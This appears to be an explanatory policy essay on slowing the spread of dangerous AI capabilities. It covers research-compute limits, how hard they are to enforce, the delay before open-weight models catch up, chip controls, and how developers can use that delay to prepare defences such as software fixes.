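If AI made researchers four times as productive, a regulator would have to cut research compute to 18% of today's level, or to 6% if AI made them ten times as productive. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed exponents. The limit would be less effective if AI researchers could learn almost as much by thinking harder as by running experiments.

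Limiting research compute has one large advantage over limiting the size of single training runs, because it directly slows the algorithmic progress that makes dangerous capabilities cheap. A limit on run size could speed up that progress, since a company that can't train a bigger model can use the spare chips for experiments that make algorithms more efficient. Limiting research compute would probably have the most effect on what Davidson calls scale-dependent algorithms, which give little or no benefit in small tests, so researchers can find them only by running large ones.

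McCandlish made a similar point in commenting on Anthropic's disclosure. According to IT之家, he expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He wants rules to take account of models' actual capabilities and how much AI is accelerating research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that laws on training compute lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

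Enforcement would be difficult because a chip running an experiment looks much like one serving a customer, and only the developer knows which is which. Anthropic has published the shares of its research compute that went to safety work and to AI-led research in one week, so a company can do this accounting if it wants to. A regulator would need access to job records, and it would have to decide whether, say, a model writing code for its own developer counts as research or as ordinary use.

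### Preparing defences during the delay

If controls and agreements only delay the spread of a capability, their value depends on how people use the extra time. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available, partly by building defences. The leading developers have a role in this preparation because they usually see a new capability first.

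Hacking is the clearest case. When a leading company finds that its model can discover flaws in widely used software, it tells the software's makers so that they can write fixes and users can install them, ideally before a freely available model can find the same flaws. The British government estimates that in mid-2026 open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leading ones at hacking. Defenders have even less time once a fix is public, because attackers can use a model such as GLM-5.3 to turn the fix into a working attack. A six-month delay does little for a hospital that updates its computers once a year.

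A company can patch a browser in days, but building vaccine factories or replacing power grid equipment takes years. A delay of 13 or 20 months would be enough for that work only if it had started before the capability appeared.

Chip controls lengthen the delay by widening the gap in compute and slowing the rival's growth, but they don't change how fast algorithms improve. They also can't stop a rival from distilling a model that is on public sale or stealing its weights. The developer's choices affect the delay too. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and a company that warns defenders during such a wait gives them time before outsiders can distil the model. Publishing a model's weights ends the delay immediately for everyone with the hardware to run it.

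A leader can also use its lead to slow down. Anthropic voluntarily postponed one pretraining run, which Nesov guesses at 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, to January 2027. In the example with a sixfold rate, a rival without controls is 11 months behind, so a leader that waited a year to study its next model would lose its whole lead. With the controls, the leader would still be about eight months ahead.
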